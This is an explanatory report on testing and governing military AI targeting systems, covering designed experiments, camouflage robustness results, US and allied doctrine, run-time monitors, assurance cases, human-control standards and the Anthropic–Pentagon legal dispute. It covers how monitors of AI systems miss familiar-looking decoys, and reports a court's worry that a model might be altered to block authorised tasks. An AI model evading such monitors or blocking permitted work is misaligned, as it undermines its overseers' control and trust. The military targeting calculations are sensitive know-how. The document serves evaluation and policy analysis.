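Testers used to working on simple equipment often change one condition at a time, which can miss failures that occur only when two conditions are combined. Suppose the drone finds 95% of launchers in all conditions except rain at night, when it finds 55%. The testers don't know this, and they can run only four sets of flights. The table compares two ways to use them.

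| Set of flights | Changing one condition at a time | Launchers found | Balanced plan | Launchers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day, dry, farmland | 95% | Day, dry, town | 95% |
| 2 | Night, dry, farmland | 95% | Night, dry, farmland | 95% |
| 3 | Day, rain, farmland | 95% | Day, rain, farmland | 95% |
| 4 | Day, dry, town | 95% | Night, rain, town | 55% |

The one-at-a-time plan never tests the drone at night in rain, so the drone appears to work in all conditions. The balanced plan, which statisticians call a designed experiment, includes every pair of settings once, so it reveals the weakness with the same amount of testing.

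The balanced plan doesn't immediately reveal the cause. The drone's average detection rate is 75% at night and 95% by day. The same 20-point gap appears between rain and dry weather, and between towns and farmland, although towns have no effect in this example. One more set of flights, at night in the rain over farmland, settles the question. If the drone also finds only 55% of targets there, the town didn't cause the drop. Designed experiments need fewer flights but leave some ambiguity at first, so testers should keep part of the budget to resolve it.

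The savings grow with the number of conditions. The five pairs of conditions in the drone's requirement make 32 combinations. Six well-chosen combinations include every pair of settings, and ten include every set of three. If the software fails only when all five bad conditions coincide, a plan of six or ten combinations may miss the failure. The designed plan reduces the number of combinations, but each one still needs enough independent trials to give a useful error rate.

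Defence Department regulations require such statistical methods, according to the Department of Defense's guidebook. These methods can cover only conditions that somebody has listed. The guidebook's list for weather alone includes temperature, humidity, sun angle and visibility, and terrain, traffic and enemy action add more conditions. The Department of Defense's manual therefore also mentions methods that depend less on a good list. In fuzz testing, a program generates random and unexpected inputs. In differential testing, two similar programs examine the same scene, and a disagreement between them suggests that at least one is faulty. However, two models trained on the same pictures may make the same mistake, which differential testing would then miss.

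### Experiments with changed scenes

Recent experiments give some idea of how much a change of scene can affect detection. Stein and colleagues, mainly at the Dutch research organisation TNO, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 kinds of military vehicle without camouflage. They tested it on seven of those kinds, using 190 ordinary photographs and 303 photographs of vehicles under real camouflage. They then trained other versions with altered images added. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on both the right label and a well-placed box around the vehicle, so it isn't the percentage of vehicles recognised.

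| Training images | Score on ordinary vehicles | Score on camouflaged vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs only | 86.6 | 56.8 |
| With black bars drawn across some images | 87.5 | 62.6 |
| With camouflage added by the Flux image editor | 87.3 | 61.4 |
| With camouflage added by the Qwen image editor | 87.7 | 69.9 |

The four versions score almost the same on ordinary vehicles but differ by up to 13 points on camouflaged ones. A programme that used ordinary held-out photographs to choose between them would be choosing more or less at random. The best version recovered less than half of the points lost to camouflage. On one of the three types of camouflage, it scored 70.9, lower than the original detector's 75.4, though both figures varied by a few points between training runs.

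Most of the photographs were close-ups in which a person could still see the vehicle plainly. The detector mainly had trouble telling similar vehicles apart, so the experiment reveals little about finding a hidden vehicle at long range. It also used only one detector and a small test set gathered from the web, so the exact size of the drop shouldn't be applied to a military system with far more training data. But the experiment shows that a good score on ordinary scenes can't replace a test on camouflaged ones.

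A civilian detector may not be accurate enough to use without military training data. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on military footage from a European Defence Fund project. The 3,316 frames, from 80 videos, had never been public, so no developer could have trained on them. The detectors only had to mark people and vehicles, without distinguishing a tank from a van. The best scored 29.3 out of 100 for average precision. On small objects seen from the air, none scored above 10 on a stricter version of the measure.

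After extra training on civilian drone footage, one detector's score improved from 17.5 to 27.1 on views from the air but fell from 26.9 to 18.9 on views from the ground. After any retraining, testers therefore need to retest the old conditions as well as those the developers were trying to improve.

Some of the low scores exaggerate the problem. The civilian detectors sometimes drew a box around a tank's hull but left out the gun barrel, and this lowered their scores even though a crew would probably have been content with the detection. The effects of viewpoint and location also cannot be separated, because all the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage came from snowy Norway. Filming both viewpoints in both countries would have made it possible to separate them.

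Recognition software makes more errors on poor images, even when the objects stay the same. *COD10K-C* (2026) is a benchmark of 2,026 images for testing software that outlines camouflaged objects, including animals and soldiers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect outline, a model that scores 0.73 on clean images may fall to 0.55 under moderate motion blur. Drones vibrate and their cameras turn quickly, so a military test that used only sharp images would leave out a common flight condition.

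Researchers often condense such results into one robustness score. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), for example, tests models on partly hidden vehicles and uses a normalised area under the curve. This score can hide a sudden failure. A model whose accuracy stays at 90% until half the vehicle is hidden and then drops to 10% has the same area as one whose accuracy declines steadily from 90% to 10%. A commander could safely use the first model as long as most of the vehicle was visible, but would need to see the whole accuracy curve to know that.

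### What the American documents require and advise

Manual 5000.101 took effect on 9 December 2024 and governs operational and live-fire testing. Live-fire testing examines how well a system survives and how much damage it does. A later change may have replaced the manual, which programme staff can check on the Pentagon's directives website. The guidebook on AI-enabled systems came out in February 2025 and the one on autonomous systems in September 2025. Both advise developmental testers, and a programme can depart from them without breaking a rule.

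The Department of Defense's manual requires the programme manager to give operational testers access to the training data and the model's technical details. The testers, working with a "trusted agent" appointed for the programme, must hold back the data that will be used to evaluate the system. The test plan must include data cards and model cards, which are short documents that record where the data came from and what the model can and can't do. It must also include a plan for monitoring the system and for testing how well people and software work together.

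The manual requires testers to test the complete system and states that they "may" also test the model by itself. This priority is sensible because a wrong label does harm only through what the system or its operator does next. But testers who skip the model tests may have trouble explaining a failure. The manual names accuracy, precision and recall as measures but leaves the required values to each programme. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve any exception to the manual for systems on the oversight list.

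The manual covers machine-learning software that never releases a weapon better than the directive on autonomous weapons does. It defines an AI-enabled system broadly enough to include a program that ranks targets on a headquarters screen, while the guidebook on autonomous systems leaves out decision aids that don't physically act. But the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which people label the training examples, and it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI. Many AI agents run on generative models. If the Pentagon's planned network of targeting agents does too, the manual's protections would not apply to it unless the department extends them.

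The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems emphasises bringing testers into a project while the developers are still refining the model, since retraining then costs less than a redesign later. It also recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a program has a certain property. A proof can show, for instance, that a gun's software never sends a firing command while the safety switch is on. But nobody could prove that the software recognises every school bus, because there is no mathematical definition of a school bus.

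Other countries' documents put more weight on principles. Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (Ministry of Defence, 2024), covers military AI in general, including targeting aids and weapons. Project teams must show senior officers responsible for AI how their system meets the ministry's ethical principles, which include reliability. India's 2024 framework for evaluating trustworthy military AI gives developers and evaluators common criteria for reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness and privacy. NATO announced in 2023 that its data and AI review board would write a certification standard that companies and institutions could use to show that their projects comply with international law and the alliance's values.

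Compliance with the American rule on withheld data is easier to check than compliance with a list of principles. An auditor can find out whether a contractor had seen the test images, while whether a targeting system is sufficiently transparent is much more a matter of opinion. But the principles cover more ground, since a system could pass a test on images the contractor had never seen and still make errors its operators can't understand.

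### Monitors for unfamiliar conditions

The system will eventually meet a scene that even careful testers left out. A run-time monitor is a separate program that watches the system while it operates and intervenes if something looks wrong. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes it as a predictable "wrapper" around the autonomous software, with the authority to put the system into a safe state.

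The simplest monitors enforce fixed rules, such as a boundary that the drone must not cross. Detecting an unfamiliar scene is harder. One method describes each image by a list of numbers and measures how far the new image lies from the training images:

*d*² = Σ ((*x*ᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)²

Here *x*ᵢ is one of the numbers for the new image, μᵢ is its average in the training images and σᵢ is its usual spread. Suppose that brightness averages 50 with a spread of 10, and sharpness averages 30 with a spread of 5. A foggy image with a brightness of 20 and a sharpness of 15 is three spreads below average on both, so *d* is √18, or about 4.2. If 95% of familiar images score below 2.4, the monitor would flag this one. A working monitor would use many more numbers, usually ones the recognition model has computed from the image.

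Like the recognition software, a monitor produces both misses and false alarms. Suppose the drone encounters 10,000 vehicles, 200 of them in unfamiliar scenes, and its software mislabels 100 of those 200. A monitor that flags 80% of unfamiliar scenes and 5% of familiar ones would raise 650 flags, only about a quarter of them justified. If it flags the mislabelled vehicles at the same 80% rate, 20 wrong labels would still get through. The crew would also receive 490 false alarms and might start to ignore the monitor's warnings.

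The monitor also measures how unfamiliar an input looks, not whether the recognition software has labelled it correctly. A good decoy is built to look familiar, and a civilian lorry may closely resemble a lorry in the training data. The software could mislabel either without triggering the monitor, so tests of the monitor need to include familiar-looking objects that the software mislabels, as well as fog and snow.

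Designers must also decide what the system does after a warning. A targeting aid can mark its label as doubtful, and a drone looking for launchers can fly home. The choice is harder for a gun that defends a ship, because ceasing fire while a missile approaches could be the most dangerous option. The guidebook acknowledges that the safe boundary is hard to define, and that the monitor takes computing power and needs its own testing.

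According to the guidebook, a programme with a validated monitor can offer weaker evidence about the autonomous software itself. That seems right for hazards that the monitor can measure directly. If a simple, well-tested device stops a gun from pointing at a village, testers needn't prove that the aiming software would never point it there. The argument is much weaker for recognition, because no monitor can measure directly whether a lorry belongs to the enemy. A programme that relaxed its recognition tests because the drone had a monitor for strange images would be relying on a check that is itself uncertain.

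### The assurance case

By the end of testing, a programme may have thousands of pages of results from different teams, and someone has to explain why those results show that the system is usable. A system can pass every review and still have a risk that none of them covered. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that looks only for ordinary software weaknesses and a safety board that checks a robot's mechanical parts. Neither checks whether an enemy could make the robot move dangerously by feeding it misleading sensor data.

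An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. Kapusta and colleagues, who work at the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, propose the same overall claim for every military AI system, which is that within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Their framework is not Pentagon policy. The Department of Defense's guidebook also recommends assurance cases, and advises people writing them to look for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence.

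The overall claim of the short case below is that, over farmland in dry daylight, the invented drone's software reports at least 90% of the launchers that stay in view for five minutes and raises no more than one false alarm in ten flying hours.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Defeater | What the programme does about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software finds enough launchers | It found the launcher on all 29 test flights, which shows 90% at 95% confidence | Every flight used one of the same two launchers | Repeats the test with other launchers, or limits the claim to those two models |
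| False alarms are rare enough | There were none in 30 flying hours, which puts the rate below one in ten hours at 95% confidence | Few lorries use the range | Flies over busier roads |
| The test scenes resemble the place of use | A comparison of crops, roads and seasons | No flight took place over snow | Excludes snow from the claim |
| The drone carries the software that passed | The installed file matches, and gives the same labels on stored images | The contractor has retrained the model | Withdraws the claim until new tests |
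| The monitor warns of scenes outside the claim | Trials in fog, smoke and snow | Some camouflaged launchers caused no warning | Tells commanders that neither the result nor the monitor covers camouflage |

The flight results by themselves concern only the trial. They apply to the field only if the scenes are similar and the software is the same, so if either claim fails, the case fails too, however good the flights were. The defeaters narrow the overall claim, which gives the commander a much clearer idea of where some trust in the drone is justified, though the programme may see the narrower claim as a loss.

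Critics object that people write assurance cases to persuade. The author usually works for the programme or its contractor, already believes that the system is safe, and looks for evidence to support that belief. A tidy diagram can make weak evidence look stronger. In 2006, for example, a British Nimrod military patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and omitted serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

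Defenders reply that every approval rests on an argument, and that writing it down gives a sceptic specific claims to challenge. A folder of test results can lead readers to assume that the test range resembled the war, without anyone having to defend that assumption. This seems a good reply as long as a sceptic reads the case and can reject it. An independent reviewer should write some of the defeaters and have access to failed tests as well as successful ones. The guidebook doesn't cover organisational roles, so it leaves open who that reviewer would be.

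## Setting the conditions of use and the human role

The assurance case for the invented drone ended in a narrow claim about farmland in dry daylight. A commander needs that claim turned into orders that specify what the system may attack, where and for how long, and what a person must do before or during each attack. These orders are the conditions of use, and American policy ties them to the test evidence. The Department of Defense requires combatant commanders to use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in a way consistent with their design, testing, certification, operator training and approval. Its AI principles also require AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing to cover those uses. Passing trials at sea therefore does not by itself authorize a weapon's use near a town.

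### From test results to limits

The simplest limits restrict use to the conditions tested, as the assurance case did by excluding snow. Other limits come from working out how much harm the system could do by mistake.

Suppose that a weapon comes across *N* civilian objects on a mission. It wrongly identifies a share *f* of them as targets, and a person or a device stops a share *s* of those mistakes before they do harm. The expected number of unintended engagements is then:

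*U* = *N* × *f* × (1 − *s*)

A commander who has decided how large *U* may be can turn this round to find how many civilian objects the weapon may meet:

*N* = *U* / (*f* × (1 − *s*))

The value of *f* should be the upper confidence limit from the trials. If the observed rate were used instead and it was zero, the formula would set no limit on where the weapon could be used.

A hypothetical navy has an armed drone whose software recognises two models of missile boat. Testers showed it 299 civilian vessels in open water and another 299 off a busy port, each in a separate encounter. It flagged none of them, so the testers can be 95% confident that *f* is below 1% in each setting. The navy will accept an average of 0.02 unintended engagements per mission, or one in 50 missions, if *f* is at the highest rate consistent with the trials.

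The drone is allowed to encounter at most two civilian vessels per mission if nobody is there to catch the software's mistakes. The limit rises to 20 if a person approves each shot and stops 90% of the mistakes, but only to four if that person stops half of them.

### One recogniser in two places

The navy wants to use the drone in a stretch of open sea and near a port town. It has warned ships to leave the open-sea area, and patrol aircraft have searched the area. At most two civilian vessels should remain there, so the navy can let the drone select and attack missile boats by itself, with a human supervising on the loop. The calculation assumes that the supervisor, who may have only seconds to step in, will not stop any mistaken attacks.

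Near the port, 300 fishing boats, ferries and yachts may pass in two hours. At a 1% error rate, the software would wrongly flag about three as targets. A person who approved each shot and caught nine mistakes in ten would still let through 0.3 on average, which is 15 times the navy's limit. So besides requiring approval of each shot, the navy confines the drone to one channel for half an hour, during which it expects about 20 civilian craft to pass.

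| Condition of use | Cleared sea area | Channel near the port |
|---|---|---|
| Target types | Two models of missile boat | The same two models, and only when under way |
| Area | A marked box of open water | One channel, away from the quays |
| Duration | Two hours from the last air search | Half an hour |
| Number of engagements | Four | One, then a new order |
| Expected civilian presence | Up to 2 vessels | Up to 20 craft |
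| If the link fails | Starts no new attack, but may finish one in its last seconds | Breaks off at once |
| Automatic shut-off | When the time, area or number runs out, or the monitor warns of an unfamiliar scene | The same, and when the operator doesn't answer in time |
| Human role | A supervisor watches and can stop an attack | A person approves each shot |

Some of these entries need more evidence than they appear to. Software that recognises a model of boat can't identify its owner, and a neutral coastguard may sail the same model. The sea area therefore has to be clear of neutral warships as well as trawlers. The software also can't detect whether a crew has surrendered unless its developers trained it to recognise the signs.

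The two-hour limit is based on how soon a stray boat could reach the area. If aircraft have searched a belt 40 kilometres wide around the area, a trawler travelling at 20 kilometres an hour needs two hours to cross it. After that, the count of two civilian vessels is out of date and the aircraft must search again. Each renewal also adds to the risk. At 0.02 expected unintended engagements per mission, fifty missions would be expected to produce one, so somebody has to keep a running total.

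Limiting the number of engagements guards against repeated errors. If the software mistakes one trawler for a missile boat, it will probably make the same mistake with the trawler's sister ships. A group of twelve drones with no limit might sink twelve trawlers before anyone understood what was happening, while a limit of four engagements for the group would save eight of them.

A lost link is the most difficult case because it leaves the drone without a supervisor. If the drone kept choosing targets, it would be an unsupervised weapon, which the navy may never have tested or approved. But if it always breaks off, an enemy can protect its boats with a cheap jammer. One compromise is to let the drone finish an attack if the link fails in the last few seconds. This is suitable in empty water, but in the channel a ferry could come round the headland in those seconds, so the drone has to turn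 away there.

The shut-off must work without the link and without the recognition software, because it is needed when either has failed. A separate device with a clock, a position receiver and a counter would do. Jamming may corrupt the position, so the clock alone should be able to end the mission. "Off" also needs a definition for a drone in flight, because the drone has to come down somewhere with a warhead on board. The navy must choose the place and make the warhead safe. Testers should cut the link and trigger the shut-off during attack runs as well as on the bench.

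### What official doctrines would permit

Every doctrine described here would permit an attack in the channel if a person approved each shot and the attack was otherwise lawful. The doctrines differ on how much a person may leave to the drone.

Just Security reports that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations described the American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", as deliberately vague because the right level changes with the surroundings. It also depends on the weapon's function, the time available and the ways the weapon might fail. Given those factors, supervision at sea and approval near the port seem sensible, but the standard doesn't require that arrangement. A commander who thought supervision was enough near the port could ask for senior review, which the sea mission would need anyway because it isn't defensive. The reviewers might refuse, but they would be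 using their own judgment rather than applying a rule. As of July 2026, Just Security knew of no report of American forces deploying a fully autonomous offensive weapon.

Britain's Ministry of Defence, in its 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It accepts that this may mean real-time supervision or control through limits set beforehand. The sea mission has both. The ministry opposes weapons without such involvement, whereas the American directive allows any class of weapon to be approved. "Involvement" is arguably a weaker word than "judgment", since someone who presses a button on a machine's advice is involved even if they exercise no judgment of their own.

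NATO's members agreed on six principles for military AI in 2021. The principles commit members to "appropriate human-machine interaction" and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. They cover all military AI, including targeting aids and weapons, but don't classify weapons or specify who must approve them. For the navy's drone, they mainly require a working way to stop it.

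China set out criteria for unacceptable weapons in a 2022 working paper for the United Nations talks. Such a weapon is lethal, runs its whole task without human involvement, can't be stopped once it starts, kills regardless of conditions and targets, and learns in ways that go beyond what people expect. The paper seems to require all five features together. If any one were enough, the class would include ordinary missiles that can't be recalled. Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five, so they would lose little by giving it up. An acceptable weapon must stay under human control, and people must be able to suspend it at any time. The navy's drone meets that condition while the link works. A drone that carried on without the link would not, but it would still be far from meeting the criteria for an unacceptable weapon. Most of the hard cases fall in this wide gap between the two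 classes.

### Meaningful human control

Many campaigners and governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. They want to prevent people from approving attacks without knowing what will happen. Just Security finds the phrase as ambiguous as the American one, and supporters of "meaningful human control" disagree about whether a person must approve each attack.

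The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined meaningful human control more precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from a theory of free will in which people control their actions when they respond to reasons and the process that leads to the action is their own. From this they derived two conditions for autonomous systems, tracking and tracing.

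Tracking means the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The navy has reasons to sink missile boats, to spare trawlers and to spare a crew that surrenders. Its software responds to the type of vessel but not to a surrender. If a supervisor sees a white flag and stops the attack, the drone and supervisor together respond to the surrender. Testers could check this with pairs of trials that differ in one morally important fact. For example, they could run an attack on a target boat, then repeat it with a white flag up and see whether the second attack stops.

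Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible. Near the port, this knowledge may be divided among the tester, who knows the 1% limit, the commander, who knows when the ferries run, and the operator, who sees the screen. If nobody combines what they know, the drone fails the condition even though someone approves every shot. Written conditions of use are the obvious place to combine it, provided that the commander reads the evidence behind them.

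On this account, control doesn't depend on where a person stands in the loop. The sea mission could satisfy both conditions without anyone approving individual shots, while an operator who approves strikes based only on a label may satisfy neither. This seems to be the account's main advantage over loop language. However, it doesn't give test writers a pass mark. Every weapon fails to respond to some relevant fact, and the two conditions don't settle how much of this failure is tolerable.

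The table applies each standard to the less supervised uses of the drone. The table's answers are interpretations, because none of the standards was written with such a case in mind.

| Standard | Supervised attacks in the cleared sea area | Supervised attacks near the port, without approval of each shot | New attacks at sea after the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Permitted after senior review | Open to approval, if officials think that enough human judgment remains | Open to approval, as an unsupervised weapon |
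| Britain | Permitted | Doubtful, because the context calls for more involvement | Possible, if the limits set beforehand are tight |
| NATO | Permitted | No clear answer | Doubtful, unless the drone can shut itself off |
| China | Not unacceptable | Not unacceptable, unless the drone attacks regardless of target | Neither acceptable nor unacceptable |
| Tracking and tracing | Permitted, if the commander understands the drone and the area really is clear | Probably not permitted, because the software misses too many relevant facts | Permitted only while the area stays as the commander understood it |

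The American and Chinese texts would forbid the least. The American text forbids no class of weapons, and the Chinese text forbids a class so narrow that it never includes the drone.

### Weapons hold, tight and free

Some people think that the armed forces already have what these doctrines are groping for. In an essay that Blaze Media (2026) carried, Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, points to weapons control statuses, which air defence crews have used for decades:

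- Under "weapons hold", a crew may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.
- Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets that it has positively identified as hostile.
- Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything that it has not positively identified as friendly.

A commander chooses the status to suit the mission, the threat and the surroundings, and may set different ones for different units. Thibeau argues that the commander exercises the controlling judgment when setting the status, so soldiers don't ask permission for every trigger pull. He would allow "tight" or "free" for an autonomous weapon in the Taiwan Strait during a declared conflict, with little civilian traffic. In central Tehran he would require "hold", so that a person authorises each engagement. He wants doctrine to reserve the permissive statuses for places where targets are easy to tell from bystanders.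 The invented navy's calculations led it to much the same division.

Weapons control statuses such as "weapons free" were made for trained people who can refuse to fire. Suppose a crew under "weapons free" sees an airliner climbing out of an airport at its scheduled time. The order permits them to fire because nobody has identified the aircraft as friendly, but they will hold fire because they know things the order left out. Software under the same order will fire unless someone has programmed the exception.

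This makes the step from "tight" to "free" much bigger for a machine. Under "tight", the navy's drone attacks only what it recognises as a missile boat, and the expected number of unintended engagements with the two civilian vessels left in the sea area is 0.02. Under "free", read literally, both vessels are permitted targets because neither is a friendly ship, so the number could rise to 2. People can also refuse a plainly unlawful order, whereas engineers can build a drone to break off only for reasons they anticipated. And a drone that has lost its link won't receive the commander's order to return from "free" to "hold".

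Thibeau answers part of this by arguing that the country already trusts commanders to set these statuses for human crews, and that civilians die when commanders choose the wrong one. Refusal is less dependable than the reply assumes. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Everyone involved was trained, but radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy in one place, and this shared picture misled them all. He authorised them to fire, they engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

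Ramos still wants a person to make lethal decisions in close combat on the ground, because he thinks people can infer intent and weigh context in ways that AI can't. He allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or in the open ocean, which is roughly where Thibeau would loosen control. Ramos's story is poor evidence that people make fewer mistakes than machines, and he grants that software that flagged contradictions might have helped him. The story is better evidence about responsibility, because he told his commander at once that the decision had been his, and he knew enough about his men and their position to answer for it. A commander who sets a drone to "weapons free" is responsible for the result in the same way only if he knows how the drone will act on that order.

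The statuses are worth keeping as the top layer, because every unit understands them and each has a named owner. But they can't replace the conditions of use, because a status sets no time limit or maximum number of engagements, and software can't apply even "positively identified" until someone chooses a threshold.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

American doctrine may be moving away from having people approve AI's actions and towards having them supervise. The Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what US forces fire at, in April 2026 without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The text isn't classified, but the newest public edition is from 2018. A new chapter on the future of targeting forecasts, as already mentioned, that AI will initiate actions while people monitor. The doctrine also predicts that AI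 will shorten the time between sensing a target and shooting at it, and raise the tempo of operations.

They also tell forces to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting warns that automation doesn't replace human thinking, and commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing. The text calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-assisted decisions, but Bloomberg found that it doesn't provide them.

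If the forecast is right, the warning will be harder to obey. If software proposed 600 targets in a ten-hour shift, one person monitoring it would have a minute for each, and less if the software were faster. The doctrine also includes the more reassuring idea of having AI compare data from several platforms to corroborate what one of them reports. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automatic check against public maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. The revised doctrine appeared weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. Bloomberg couldn't establish whether the revision reflects lessons from the Iran war.

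The Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions can be true today even if the new chapter is right about the future. The value of that assurance also depends on which decisions count as critical. In the naval example, an official could classify the order that opens the sea area as critical and each shot inside it as routine.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

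Until 2026, arguments about conditions of use were mostly between armed forces, lawyers and campaigners. Then a supplier, Anthropic, tried to keep conditions of its own. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its large language model, Claude, since 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon always barred lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what followed. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

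Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal the following month in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. (The department now also uses this older name.) He wrote that today's frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", that without proper oversight such weapons can't exercise the critical judgment of trained troops, and that the guardrails they need don't exist yet. But he called the partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital, thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence, and said that Anthropic had offered to help make them reliable.

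The Pentagon's stated reason was that it must be free to use any technology it acquires for any lawful purpose, without vendors dictating operational uses, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, accused Amodei of wanting to control the military personally.

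The two sides were closer on the use itself than this suggests. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department didn't want to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". But a stated intention can change, and Anthropic wanted a contract term. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reports that Anthropic complained the department's last draft had made "virtually no progress" on preventing the two uses.

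The term "fully autonomous weapons" is also less clear than either side's rhetoric suggests. Amodei defined them as weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely. The navy's drone in the cleared sea area has a supervisor, so it might fall outside that definition, although it meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. Bloomberg, however, described Anthropic as insisting that humans make the final decision to use force, a requirement that would rule out the drone.

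Amodei's public statement gave no error rate, task or test conditions for the reliability claim. In emails to Michael, he based it on the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail. "Not reliable enough" can't be checked until someone specifies a weapon, a target and a pass mark. A language model that helps to plan a route poses different risks from one that picks targets, and the published evidence doesn't support his claim for every possible use in an autonomous weapon. It is still reasonable advice for a particular programme, because American policy already requires the programme to show that the weapon works. Hegseth's praise for Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting isn't evidence of reliability either.

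When Anthropic held out, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and the results conflict. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she permanently blocked that designation. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

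On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to block tasks the department considered authorised. The majority did not dispute Lin's conclusions. Under the statute before it, the company's conduct mattered regardless of its motives.

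The courts described Anthropic's limits differently. Lin found that the usage policy was purely contractual, and that the company could neither enforce it technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used the model. Under the safety standard, such a policy is a procedure rather than an engineered safeguard. The appeals judges stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude. Both accounts can be true, because a developer trains a model before delivery and may have no access to it afterwards.

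The appeals judges also cited the technology's unpredictability. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Those remarks somewhat support Amodei's reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. The same concerns would apply to a replacement model, because the government conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier than other black-box models.

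For now, the surviving designation governs in practice. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Other federal agencies may still use Anthropic's products under the September ruling. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

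Neither ruling settles whether Claude, or any similar model, is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon. With the contracts gone, no agreement with Anthropic binds the Pentagon to the company's two restrictions. A supplier that accepts the "any lawful use" clause can't add such limits by contract, so the limits on its software have to come from the law, the Pentagon's own policy and the conditions that commanders set.

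## Testing whether operators can supervise the system

The hypothetical navy let its drone encounter up to 20 civilian craft near the port because it assumed that an operator would stop nine in ten mistaken attacks. Nobody had measured that rate. A programme that relies on a person as a safeguard should test that safeguard as it would test a fuse or a radio. It should define what the operator must do, measure how often operators fail to do it, and state the conditions in which the result holds.

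To supervise the system, an operator has to notice that an attack is starting, judge whether the target is right, and get a command to the weapon while it can still turn away. An operator who is bad at any one of these won't stop many attacks.

### A time budget for one operator

Suppose a supervised weapon announces an attack 10 seconds before the last moment a stop command would work. The operator takes 3 seconds to notice the alert and 5 to judge the target, and the link takes 1 to carry the picture and the command, which leaves 1 second to spare.

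If the weapon starts two attacks at once, the operator needs another 5 seconds to judge the second target, or 14 seconds in all. The second attack goes ahead unsupervised, although the operator is at the screen and the stop button works. For a window *W*, a noticing time *n*, a judging time *j* and a link delay *l*, the number of simultaneous attacks that one person can supervise is:

*k* = (*W* − *n* − *l*) / *j*, rounded down

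Here that is 6 / 5, which rounds down to one. Supervising four attacks at once would take a window of 24 seconds.

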